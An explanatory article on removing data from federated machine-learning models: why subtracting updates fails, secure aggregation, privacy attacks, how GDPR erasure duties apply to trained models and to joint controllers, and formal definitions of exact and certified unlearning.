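# Honouring deletion requests in federated machine learning

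## How federated training works and why deletion is hard in it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without collecting the data in one place. Each party trains the model on its own records and passes on only the resulting changes to the model. The name comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed training keyboard and photo models on the phones that held the data. The method has since spread, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, mention keyboards and speech recognition at Google and Apple, medical models that span several hospitals, and fraud detection across banks.

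In federated training, the raw data stay where they are, but the shared model learns from them and is sent elsewhere. When a person later asks for their personal data to be erased, or a party leaves the federation, deleting the records is the easy part, because the model still reflects them. Researchers call changing a trained model so that chosen data no longer influence it "unlearning". This is considerably harder in a federation than in a single data centre because of how the training runs.

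### One round of training

In most federations, a server called the coordinator runs the training in rounds. It picks some of the participants (called clients in the technical literature) and sends them the current shared model, which is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters. Each participant trains the model on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, computes how the model's error on them would change with each parameter (the gradient), and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this with the next batch, often going through all its data several times, and then sends the resulting model back. The coordinator averages the models it receives to produce the shared model for the next round.

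McMahan and colleagues named this procedure federated averaging. Its formula is

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the local model that participant $k$ returns in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of examples it holds, and $n$ is the total for all participants in the round. A hospital with 2,000 of 10,000 scans thus counts for a fifth. A participant can just as well send the difference between the model it received and the model it ended up with. This difference is its update, $\Delta_t^k$, and the formula becomes

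$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_t^{k}$$

The coordinator cannot remove a participant's contribution later just by deleting its term from this expression, because each update depends on the model from which the participant started.

In federated training, an update depends by design on the model it was computed from. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, the average performed badly. When the two networks shared a starting point and each trained on its own 600 examples, the average was clearly better than either network. Every round therefore starts all participants from the same model, and an update that corrects that model may do nothing useful when applied to a different one.

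### Kinds of federation

Ordinary distributed training also spreads computation over many machines, but every machine can read any part of a shared dataset, which the operator can shuffle and divide freely. In a federation, the division of the data is fixed in advance and can take several forms.

A federation of organisations, such as banks or hospitals, typically has between 2 and 100 participants, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). The coordinator knows them by name, and they are almost always online and able to take part in every round. A federation of devices can include up to ten billion phones or sensors, but only a fraction are available at any one time, since a phone usually has to be idle, charging and on wi-fi. The coordinator cannot address a particular phone. Most phones take part in training a model at most once,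 and 5% or more of those in a round drop out before they finish. Daly and colleagues report that when Google trained a Japanese keyboard model this way over 38 days, 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices contributed. Retraining after a deletion request is much harder with devices than with organisations, because the coordinator can ask a few hospitals to train again but cannot reassemble the phones that trained the original model.

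Some federations have no coordinator. Participants exchange models with a few neighbours and average them, which produces many local models that gradually converge rather than a single shared one. There is also no central place where anyone could remove a contribution.

Federated systems also differ in how data is divided among the parties. Ten hospitals that hold the same kinds of data about different patients would use horizontal federated learning. Vertical federated learning is for parties with different data about the same people, such as a bank and a shop that have customers in common. In the vertical case, the parties usually exchange intermediate results of the calculation instead of whole models, and erasing one customer affects both parties' data.

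### What updates and models give away

A single update can reveal private information. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model that has, for each word in its vocabulary, at least one parameter whose gradient is non-zero only if the user has typed that word. Anyone who sees the update from one phone can tell which words its owner has recently typed. Recovering training data from updates, gradients or models in this way is called a reconstruction attack. A membership inference attack only tries to guess, from a model's behaviour, whether given data were used in training. Even this could be damaging with a tumour model, because a correct guess discloses that somebody was a patient.

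The finished model can also leak information about its training data. For their survey *Federated Unlearning*, Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers with and without one participant. When bird photographs were spread evenly across the federation, accuracy on new pictures hardly differed (70.7% with the participant, 69.4% without), but accuracy on the participant's own training pictures was 99.5% with and 68% without. Membership inference exploits gaps of this size. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) considers reconstruction from updates difficult and successful only for a fraction of the training data, but warns against assuming that updates or models are anonymous.

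The usual protection for updates is secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the coordinator see only their sum. In its simplest form, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number for every parameter, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the true updates are 3 and 5 and the secret number is 40, the coordinator receives 43 and −35. It can learn little from either number alone, but they still add up to 8. (The real protocol uses modular arithmetic, which makes each masked value look perfectly random.) If a phone dropped out halfway, the masks it shares with others would not cancel. Participants therefore first give one another encrypted fragments of their secrets, from which a large enough group can rebuild whatever is missing. Each also adds a further mask of its own, so that this recovery cannot expose an update that merely arrives late. The protocol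 of Bonawitz and colleagues works even if up to a third of the participants drop out. With about a thousand users and a million parameters, it increases traffic by a factor of 1.73.

Secure aggregation also makes deletion harder. Romandini and colleagues point out that a coordinator that cannot inspect individual updates cannot roll training back to an earlier round and leave one of them out. Secure aggregation also doesn't change what goes into the finished model, which still incorporates the full sum of the updates.

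### Ten hospitals, one patient, one departure

Suppose that ten hospitals train a model to outline tumours in scans. The European Union's briefing describes a real brain-tumour project of this type, which came about because no single site had enough data. A coordinator combines the hospitals' updates over many rounds, and all ten hospitals put the finished model to use. A patient of one hospital then asks for the erasure of her data. Some months later that hospital leaves the federation and wants to withdraw everything it contributed. The patient's request concerns a handful of scans among thousands, the departure an entire dataset. In both cases traces remain in a number of places:

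- Local records: the scans themselves, with their labels, backups and any copies that the hospital prepared for training.
- Stored updates: McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to keep updates after the coordinator had applied them. Some removal methods depend on keeping them, however. In the scheme of *Federated Unlearning* (2020) the coordinator retains every participant's updates at regular intervals, precisely in order to be able to remove somebody later.
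- Checkpoints: coordinators save earlier versions of the shared model, either to recover from a crash or, as in *SIFU* (2022), to have a version to which they can return when a participant asks for removal.
- Participants' copies: each hospital received the shared model at the start of every round in which it took part, and the finished model after that. Nine other hospitals have it, and so does the one that left.
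- Derived models: a hospital may have adapted the shared model to its own scanners, or trained a smaller model to imitate it. Engineers also tend to train several variants before they choose one, and the rejected variants learned from the same patients.

Lawyers as much as engineers need to work out which of these traces the law covers and who must remove them. Technically, handling the scans is ordinary record-keeping, but handling the models is hard.

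The list also changes with the design of the system. Google's keyboard training, as Daly and colleagues describe it, no longer computes updates on the phone. Phones instead encrypt the training data and upload it, and only specially isolated server processors running a publicly logged program can decrypt it. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) had outlined this move two years earlier, partly because conventional training on phones does not extend to large language models. The list now includes encrypted uploads on a server and encrypted recovery files from which an interrupted run can resume. The decryption keys expire, after 30 days in the paper's example, so the uploads become unreadable without a deletion request. The system enforces this expiry on a "best-effort basis", and it does not affect the trained model.

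A departed hospital's influence on the model may not fade as the others continue training. Romandini and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 500 participants, 4% of them active per round, and one participant leaving after round 50 of 100. Where all participants had similar data, the model still performed better on the leaver's data at the end of training than a model that had never been trained on it. Where the data differed strongly between participants, this difference vanished after a few rounds. Ten hospitals with comparable scanners and patients seem closer to the first case, and each has far more influence on the model than one participant in 500. Fading also requires further training, so a finished model keeps whatever influence remains.

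### Why subtraction fails

Even if the coordinator has kept the departing hospital's updates, subtracting them does not correctly undo its contribution, as a toy model with a single parameter shows. Participants A, B and C hold equal amounts of data. The target value for the parameter is 0 for A and B, and 9 for C. The shared model starts at 0, and in each round every participant moves the parameter halfway towards its own target.

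| Round | Model at start | Updates of A and B | Update of C | C's share (one third) | Model at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.75 and −0.75 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 2.25 |

Now C leaves. Subtracting its shares gives 2.25 − 1.5 − 1.25 = −0.5, whereas retraining without C gives 0, because A and B start at their target. The error comes from how A and B responded to C's first update. That update had helped move the model to 1.5, so in round two A and B each sent an update of −0.75 to bring it back towards 0. Each update was weighted by a third, so together they contributed −0.5, which stays in the total after C's shares are removed. Averaging only the recorded updates of A and B, as if they had always been the only participants, gives −0.75, which is even further from 0.

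More rounds increase the damage. The shared model settles near 3, where C pushes it up by about 1 per round and A and B together push it down by the same amount. Subtracting C's pushes leaves the downward ones to accumulate. After ten rounds, subtraction leaves the parameter at about −8, which suits none of the three and is far outside the range from 0 to 3 in which the model had moved.

Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022), in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*, put the general case into a formula. With $N$ equal participants, the model without participant $N$ is

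$$M'_F = M_F-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\Delta M_t^{N}+\sum_{t}\epsilon_t$$

The first two terms are the final model and the subtraction. The last corrects for what Wu and colleagues call skew, the change in the other participants' updates, and it grows with the number of rounds. In the toy example it is 0.5 after two rounds. Wu and colleagues knew of no way to calculate it without retraining on the original data. *Update Selective Parameters* (2024) describes the same difficulty: removing one update from one round makes the later updates useless, because participants computed them from a model that would not have existed without it.

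Subtracting a participant's updates can sharply reduce a real network's accuracy. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues trained a range of models with ten participants, one of whom was an attacker who planted a hidden misbehaviour. Subtracting the attacker's updates removed most of the misbehaviour, but it also cut accuracy to 32.9% on a standard set of small photographs, against 84.3% for retraining, and to 11.2% on traffic signs, against 99.6%. A language model that judged film reviews, which had already been trained on general text, reached 91.6% after subtraction and 92.4% after retraining. Its accuracy probably held up because federated training changed its parameters only slightly, which left the other participants little to react to. The researchers use subtraction only as a first step and then repair the model.

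### Why not simply start again

Retraining from scratch on the retained data, which is everything except the data to be removed, avoids all of this. Researchers judge the shortcuts against the resulting model, called the retrained reference. For the ten hospitals, retraining would mean repeating the entire training for one patient, and again for the next. It also requires that the other nine are still willing to take part and still have the data they used the first time. Wu and colleagues doubt this where devices have little storage and may delete their data at any time after training. In Google's newer design, the stored uploads also become unreadable when their keys expire. Retraining also doesn't lead to one definite model, because the choice of participants and the order of the examples are random, so two faithful runs on identical data can produce different models.

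A shortcut needs information that no single party has. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, compare what each party can see. The coordinator has all the updates (unless secure aggregation hides them) but none of the scans. The departing hospital has the scans but only its own updates, and the remaining hospitals have neither the scans nor anyone else's updates. If the patient's hospital corrects its own copy of the model and sends in the result, the coordinator averages it with nine uncorrected copies and most of the correction disappears. Everyone therefore has to cooperate, including a participant that may have good reason to leave. Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, still count requests from participants that have dropped out as difficult cases. If the hospital in the example had left before its patient asked for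 erasure, the federation would have lost the only party that could identify her scans.

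## What data-protection law requires to be deleted, and by whom

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives rights to individuals, so the patient can ask for erasure under Article 17. The departing hospital has no such right, and whether it can withdraw what it contributed depends on its contract with the other members of the federation. The GDPR is relevant to the hospital's withdrawal only if its patients make their own requests or the hospital has lost its legal basis for using their scans.

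The duty under Article 17 falls on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must erase a person's data without undue delay if at least one of six grounds applies:

- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis.
- The person objects to processing based on a public-interest task or on the controller's "legitimate interests", and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. (An objection to direct marketing always succeeds.)
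- The controller processed the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires erasure.
- An online service obtained the data from a child by consent.

The controller may refuse to erase data that it needs for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, or legal claims. It may also keep data for archiving, research or statistics, but only where erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it. Cost is not in itself an exception. A hospital that trained its model in a research project could try to rely on the research exception. It would struggle to show that removing one patient's scans would seriously impair a study of thousands, but would have a better case if erasure meant repeating the whole study.

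The patient's ground for requesting deletion depends on the hospital's legal basis for using her scans. If she consented, she can simply withdraw that consent. If the hospital relied on a public-interest task or on legitimate interests, she has to object for reasons specific to her situation, and the hospital can weigh its reasons against hers.

Under Article 12, the controller has one month to respond, or three if requests are complex or numerous. Under Article 19, it must tell everyone it disclosed the data to about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Under Articles 11 and 12(2), a controller with no need to identify people does not have to keep or collect extra information just to answer requests. It can refuse a request if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.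 The patient's hospital knows which scans are hers, but a coordinator that received only masked updates does not know which patients' data was used to compute them.

The GDPR does not mention trained models. The legal case for erasing a person's data from one rests on three premises: that a model can contain personal data, that the right to erasure then applies to the model, and that erasing data from a model means removing the data's influence on it. European regulators accept the first two with qualifications, but the third is disputed.

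### Whether a model contains personal data

The main European text on this is *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national supervisory authorities that enforce data-protection law. The EDPB wrote it to answer four questions from the Irish authority. Velli (2025) notes in *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* that such an opinion is limited to the questions an authority submits. None of the Irish authority's four questions was about how to handle erasure requests, so the Opinion contains only scattered remarks on them.

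Training can leave information about people "absorbed" in a model's parameters, as the EDPB puts it. Nobody can look this information up like a record, but information can relate to a person however it is encoded. The EDPB therefore holds that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Models built to reproduce particular people's data, such as one that imitates somebody's voice, do contain personal data. For all other models, an authority has to decide case by case.

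A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data were used to train it, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model, including by statistical inference, or obtain them through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. What is reasonably likely depends, for example, on how unusual the training records are, who can access the model, what else those people know, and how much time and money an attack would take.

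The test applies to each person separately, so a model with a low average rate of leakage would still fail if it had memorised a single patient with a rare tumour. A model that outlines tumours is unlikely to reveal a name when queried, but all ten hospitals hold its full parameters, and the EDPB wants the assessment to cover direct access as well. The EDPB also lists membership inference among the attacks to test for, and notes that surviving known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. It is less clear whether successful membership inference alone would make a model personal data. For a tumour model there is a good argument that it would, since membership of the training set is itself health information.

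If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its use and there is nothing in it to erase. In the EDPB's view, this holds even if the training was unlawful, although an authority can still act against the training itself. Anonymity is therefore a controller's best answer to an erasure request, but the controller has to demonstrate it. If its documents do not convince the authority, the authority can treat that as a separate breach.

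In federated training, the updates need assessing as well as the model. According to a June 2025 briefing on federated learning by the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish data protection authority, personal data may be present on each participant's device, in what participants exchange, and in the local and shared models. Whether an update or model contains personal data depends on whether anyone could extract information about a person whose data were used in training. The two authorities want controllers to decide this case by case, and to assess the updates before the system starts running. The answer may also differ between the parties. In September 2025, in a dispute over survey comments labelled with code numbers, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot find out whose they are. An update might therefore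 be personal data for the hospital that computed it but not for the coordinator.

The briefing does not discuss unlearning or erasure from the shared model. The two authorities list simpler consent management among the benefits of federated learning, because the training data stay on the device. But withdrawing consent on the device does not change the shared model.

### From the training data to the model

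The French supervisory authority, the CNIL, states in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that people can exercise their rights, including erasure, over training datasets and over any model that is not anonymous. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing, such as training, unlawful. But storing personal data is also processing, so if the model still contains the patient's data, the hospital needs a legal basis for continuing to store them.

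Identifying a person's data in a model is a more serious obstacle. Each record's contribution is spread across the parameters, and the CNIL thinks controllers generally cannot currently find everything a model has memorised about a person without that person's help. Where it is not obvious that the model contains her data, the controller may be able to show under Article 11 that it cannot identify her. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of legal and technical work on erasure from models, warns that Article 11 could become a dangerous loophole if controllers read it too broadly.

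Grasshoff and colleagues also doubt that a controller has to probe its model. They read Article 11 as prohibiting a controller from processing additional information solely to identify somebody, and attacking a model to find one person could expose others. But under Article 11 the controller is only "not obliged" to process such information, so it may still do so where it has a legal basis.

For the ten hospitals, the loophole is narrower than for a company that trained on text from the web, because the patient's hospital can find her scans. Where the training data still exist, the CNIL suggests first identifying the person in the data, then checking whether the model has memorised them. If the controller cannot determine this, it should tell the patient that the model may have memorised her data. However, the CNIL does not require controllers to keep training data just to answer later requests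 or retrain. A hospital that deletes its scans promptly after training, as data minimisation may well require, may then be unable to check the model for a patient's data or retrain it without them.

### Whether the influence has to go

Article 17 requires the controller to erase personal data but does not refer to the data's influence on a model. A record can shift a model's parameters without being memorised, so Grasshoff and colleagues insist that any assessment examine the model as well as its training data. In the toy example above, participant C had moved the single parameter to 2.25 after two rounds. C's target value cannot be worked out from that number alone, but somebody who knew the training procedure, and knew that A and B both had a target of 0, could multiply it by four to get C's target of 9. Whether the influence amounts to personal data thus depends on what else an attacker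 is reasonably likely to know.

This makes the usual technical goal, a model that matches the retrained reference, stricter than the law in some cases. If nothing about the patient can be recovered from the model, the hospital arguably has nothing to erase from it, even though retraining would produce slightly different parameters. Otherwise, the hospital must erase what is recoverable, and the dispute is over how much effort the patient can demand.

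Juliussen, Rui and Johansen's *Algorithms that forget* (2023), as quoted by Grasshoff and colleagues, argues that a request for full retraining "has a legal basis in Art. 17 of the GDPR" because retraining is the only method with a theoretically proven guarantee. The CNIL also considers retraining the most effective method, but allows controllers to refuse it where it would be disproportionate. It weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure would do against the controller's freedom to run a business, taking into account the computing and staff costs of retraining and its environmental impact.

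The CNIL gives two examples. In the first, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that was trained on many public sources and whose developer properly informed users. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. In the second, a claimant discovers that a model trained on real claims to help insurers reveals the financial settlement of his case in response to certain questions. The controller must in principle offer a solution, even though the claimant had not objected to being in the training data.

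The CNIL derives its balancing test from the right to object, treating erasure as largely a consequence of that right. The GDPR does provide for weighing the two sides' reasons when a person objects, but this approach works less well for the other grounds for erasure. Article 17 contains no such balancing when a person withdraws consent and no other legal basis exists, or when the processing was unlawful. Cost and effort are considerations in the duties to inform others, but not in the duty to erase or its exceptions. The wording therefore favours Juliussen and colleagues' position for a patient who had consented, and the CNIL's for one who can only object.

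The argument for a right to retraining also has a gap, because Article 17 does not require a mathematical proof of erasure. The lack of one therefore does not by itself rule out methods that need less computation. Full retraining is also not the only method with a guarantee, since Grasshoff and colleagues describe exact unlearning algorithms that have formal guarantees. It is unsettled how far short of a guarantee a method may fall. The Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* calls it debatable whether approximate unlearning would count as the "complete and permanent erasure" that some privacy laws envisage. Neither the CNIL's guidance nor a scholarly article binds a court.

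If the shared model did disclose something about the patient, her case would resemble the insurance claimant's much more than the public figure's. Her data are sensitive and were never public, and the ten hospitals can repeat their training for a small fraction of what it costs to train a large language model. They would not have to retrain for every request, because the CNIL accepts periodic retraining that deals with several at once. If the next retraining falls outside the three-month limit, the CNIL suggests filtering the model's outputs, provided that users cannot bypass the filter. A filter can remove names from generated text, but it is hard to see what it would remove from the outline of a tumour. Filtering also leaves the data in the parameters, which all ten hospitals hold.

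According to the CNIL, a controller that can justifiably refuse a deletion request today may have to grant it later if unlearning techniques improve. Using those techniques could then conflict with the controller's other legal duties. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that unlearning can make a model less accurate, or less accurate for some groups than for others. The GDPR has principles of accuracy and fairness, and the EU's AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy from high-risk systems, which include many medical ones.

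### Voluntary unlearning and compulsory deletion

The EDPB mentions unlearning mainly as an optional safeguard. A controller that relies on legitimate interests must show that people's interests do not override its own, and measures beyond what the law requires can help it do so. Paragraph 102 of the Opinion gives examples. The controller could wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them, so that people have a chance to object. It could let people opt out unconditionally, or erase data on request even where none of the grounds in Article 17 applies. It could also let people report that a model has memorised or repeated their data, and then assess which unlearning techniques would deal with the problem. For models already in use, the Opinion also lists techniques intended to remove or suppress personal data.

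Unlearning may not always be voluntary. The EDPB says that some measures on its list may be legally required, depending on the circumstances, and that a controller cannot count what it already has to do as an extra safeguard. If Article 17 entitles the patient to erasure from the model, the hospital's offer to unlearn her scans does not count as an extra safeguard. A federation that could easily honour every request would still have a stronger case for relying on legitimate interests in the first place.

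Waiting before training is also one of the few measures on the list that avoid the technical problem. If a hospital informs its patients and gives them two months to object, it can delete the objectors' scans with an ordinary database operation before training starts, though this doesn't help patients who change their minds later.

According to the EDPB, a data-protection authority that finds an infringement can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the controller to erase the part of a dataset that it processed unlawfully. If partial erasure is not possible, the authority can order the deletion of the whole dataset, the model, or both. It can act without waiting for a complaint. The measure must be proportionate, given the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the amount of data, and what is technically and financially feasible. The authority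 may also consider remedies that the controller could apply itself, such as retraining.

Suppose that one of the ten hospitals had no legal basis for using its scans. If the federation can only offer to delete those scans, it risks losing the entire model, including what the nine lawful datasets contributed. If it can retrain the model without that hospital's data, or convincingly remove the data's influence, it can propose that milder remedy instead.

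This may also concern the other hospitals. If an authority orders the deletion of unlawfully processed data, the controller must stop using those data in the model too. The EDPB also expects an organisation that deploys another organisation's model to have checked, in proportion to the risk, that the developer did not train it on unlawfully processed data. The deploying organisation could hardly claim ignorance if a court or authority had already found an infringement.

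### Who has to act

The GDPR assigns duties according to who decides the purpose and means of the processing, whatever the parties call themselves. Each of the ten hospitals is a controller for its own patient records. For the joint training, they are most likely joint controllers under Article 26, because they agree on a common purpose and the training works only because all of them take part. The EDPB does not discuss federated learning, but it requires those who develop or deploy a model to settle their roles before processing starts, and it asks authorities to consider joint control where several parties' activities are inextricably linked.

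The coordinator's duties depend on what it decides. A computing firm that runs the server strictly on the hospitals' instructions is a processor, which must help them answer requests but is not itself obliged to the patient to erase data. A company that initiated the project, chose the model's design and plans to sell the result is very probably a joint controller, even if it never saw a scan. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the operator of a Facebook fan page, that joint controllers need not all have access to the personal data. It added that joint responsibility is not necessarily equal responsibility.

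The GDPR requires joint controllers to divide up their responsibilities, including who handles requests, but the patient can turn to any of them regardless of what they agreed. She could write to a hospital that has never treated her, or to the coordinator. Neither could find her scans without her own hospital's help, which is a problem if that hospital has already left. Although the GDPR does not prescribe such terms, a sensible agreement would oblige a departing hospital to keep answering these queries for as long as the model is in use, and oblige the rest to act on the answers.

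Roles are usually simpler to assign when training runs on phones. The company that designs the keyboard and runs the coordinator decides the purposes and means of processing, so it remains the controller even though training runs on other people's devices. The European Union's briefing confirms that decentralised training does not exempt a provider from data-protection law. Identifying the user is harder here, especially under secure aggregation. She can delete the data on her phone, but for the shared model the company has a strong argument under Article 11.

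After training, each hospital uses its copy of the model on its own patients and for its own purposes, so it is probably a controller in its own right for that use and a recipient of any personal data the model contains. The EDPB notes that when a model's developer erases unlawfully processed data, Article 19 may require it to notify the organisation that deploys the model. The CNIL wants the controller to supply users with the new version after retraining, if necessary under a contract that lets them use only regularly updated versions. It also recommends encouraging recipients to delete or replace earlier versions.

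### Models that nobody can trace

Notification works only if the controller knows who has the model. Grasshoff and colleagues use the term "models in the dark" for models derived from earlier ones further down the supply chain, without enough transparency for others to trace them. For example, a developer adapts a model and passes it on, the next company combines it with another, and a third offers the result as a service. Each typically knows only its immediate suppliers and customers. If the original model contained personal data, any model derived from it may contain them too. Grasshoff and colleagues based this finding on an analysis of published work and did not trace actual models or count how many still held personal data, so the size of the problem is unknown.

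What the controller has to do depends on how it released the model:

| How the controller provides the model | Legal duty after erasure | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| As a service on its own servers | Update its own copy | None beyond the erasure itself |
| As a file sent to known recipients | Inform each one, unless impossible or disproportionate (Article 19) | Sending out large files and making recipients switch |
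| As a public download | Take reasonable steps to inform other controllers (Article 17(2)) | Most recipients are unknown |

The last case is close to hopeless in practice because so many copies can exist. Grasshoff and colleagues cite Meta's figure of more than a billion downloads for its Llama models. They suggest that developers could build in an update mechanism like those in ordinary software, although nobody could force users of a freely downloadable model to keep it on.

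Our ten hospitals belong in the middle row at first, since the coordinator knows where it sent the shared model. They no longer belong there once one hospital adapts the model to its scanners and gives the adapted version to the scanners' manufacturer, which uses it to train a product for sale. Sending the hospital a corrected shared model does not correct the product unless the hospital repeats its adaptation and the manufacturer repeats its training. The manufacturer may never have heard of the federation, and the patient may encounter the product at another clinic with no way of knowing that her scans contributed to it.

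Updating every copy also creates a privacy risk. Anyone who keeps the old version can compare it with the new one, and the difference may reveal the data that the controller removed. Grasshoff and colleagues conclude that this risk may sometimes make large-scale updates undesirable. Logging every recipient and limiting further transfers by contract seem more promising, and a federation of hospitals can require both before it releases anything.

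### Pending changes, the UK and California

The EU is revising the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. As of early December 2026, the GDPR changes are still under negotiation, so the existing text applies. Only the part on the AI Act has moved faster, with negotiators provisionally agreeing on it on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

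The member states settled their position on the GDPR part of the Digital Omnibus on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The Commission had proposed to make the definition depend on whether the organisation holding the data can identify the person, which would have helped coordinators argue that the updates they hold are not personal data. The member states' position would also make AI training easier. The campaign group noyb objects to "massive loopholes for AI" (*AI*, 2026). Its *Ranking* (2026) covers more than 1,000 amendments in the European Parliament to the package's privacy rules. The Commission and the legislators were still working on the text on 23 November, according to Duball's *McGrath unpacks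 European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (2026).

Under one clause in the Commission's original proposal, a controller that discovers health data or other sensitive data in a model, despite having tried to keep them out, would have to remove them. If removal took disproportionate effort, the controller could instead prevent the data from being used in the model's outputs or disclosed. This would give suppression a legal footing that it lacks in Article 17, but only for data included by accident, so it would not cover the scans that the hospitals included deliberately.

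The UK kept Article 17 in its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. In its guidance on AI, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, took a position similar to the EDPB's. An organisation that deletes someone's training data does not also have to erase the models based on them, unless the models contain those data or allow others to infer them. In that case, the organisation may have to retrain or delete the models.

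California's Consumer Privacy Act is more explicit about models. Since January 2025, its definition of personal information has covered information in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. But its right to deletion is narrower than Europe's. The right applies to information that a business collected from the person making the request, and the Act exempts patient information covered by federal or state medical-privacy law. A hospital patient in California could therefore seldom use this right to have her scans removed from a model.

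## What it means for a model to have forgotten someone

The GDPR gives rights to people, but much of the research on federated unlearning is about removing participants. What counts as success depends on which data a model should forget, so that has to be settled first.

### Participants, records and classes

*SCALE* (2026), a paper on unlearning in mobile networks, distinguishes three kinds of request. In participant-level removal, a participant leaves the federation and the model should forget everything that participant contributed. In record-level removal, a participant stays in the federation but asks for particular records to be removed. Class-level removal covers the examples with a given label, such as all scans of one type of tumour. *FedCARE* (2026), a method that supports all three, handles a class-level request by having every remaining participant delete its own examples of that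 class. According to *Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning* (2025), the model should then be unable to recognise the class.

Removing a record, a class or a participant is mathematically the same problem. If $D$ is all the training data and $D_f$ is the data to be forgotten, the retained data are $D_r = D \setminus D_f$, however $D_f$ was chosen. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) therefore treats participant and class removal as special cases of record removal. In practice, the kind of request limits the choice of method. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* that some methods need both the data to be forgotten and the participant's other data, and neither is available once the participant has left.

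*Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* also states that participant removal "most directly corresponds" to the right to be forgotten. This is nearly true if the participant is one person's phone, because removing the phone's contribution removes its owner's, unless she also contributed from another device, such as a tablet. Removing the phone's whole contribution may still remove more than she wants if her request was about a single message.

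Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* that when hospitals, banks or schools train a model together, the people in the records need protection rather than the institutions. Suppose a patient has six of her hospital's 2,000 scans, and the federation has 10,000 in total. Participant-level removal, which removes all of a hospital's data, would delete her six scans along with 1,994 that nobody had asked to erase, and the model would lose a fifth of its training data.

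One person's records can be spread over several participants. In *ULDP-FL*, Kato, Xiong and colleagues (2023) give the examples of a customer with several credit-card companies and a patient diagnosed with the same disease at several hospitals. If a patient was scanned at one hospital and operated on at another, removing the first hospital's contribution will not make the model forget her. Her forget data are her records at every hospital. To find them, the hospitals have to match patients' identities, and unless they do this cryptographically, each may learn where else its patients have been treated.

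Participant-level removal fits a request from a departing hospital, which is not a data subject. Class-level removal fits a personal request only when each label stands for one person, as in a face-recognition model.

### Exact, certified and approximate removal

Once the forget data are fixed, the target is the retrained reference. Since two retraining runs can differ, this reference is a probability distribution over possible models. Removal is exact if it produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining does. Ng and colleagues use "exact unlearning" as another name for retraining from scratch, but procedures that need less computation can also qualify. For example, if a hospital joined in round 50, the federation can go back to the model from round 49 and continue training without the hospital, since nothing up to that point depended on its data.

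Certified removal allows a difference from the reference, but puts a provable limit on it. Let $U$ be the model after removal and $R$ a model retrained on the retained data. Removal is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R\in S]+\delta$$

$$\Pr[R\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U\in S]+\delta$$

The inequality comes from differential privacy, where it compares training on two datasets that differ in one record. Here it compares removal with retraining. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, removal is exact.

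The set $S$ can stand for any outcome, such as an attacker's test indicating that the patient was in the training data. Suppose the test gives this result for 1% of retrained models, all of them false alarms. With $\varepsilon=1$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7, so the test can give the same result for at most about 2.7% of models after removal, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit is 1.1%. With $\varepsilon=5$, the factor is 148, so the limit is above 100% and the guarantee is worthless for this outcome.

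$\delta$ also has to be very small. With $\delta=0.01$, a procedure could retrain properly 99 times out of 100, do nothing the other time, and still satisfy the definition.

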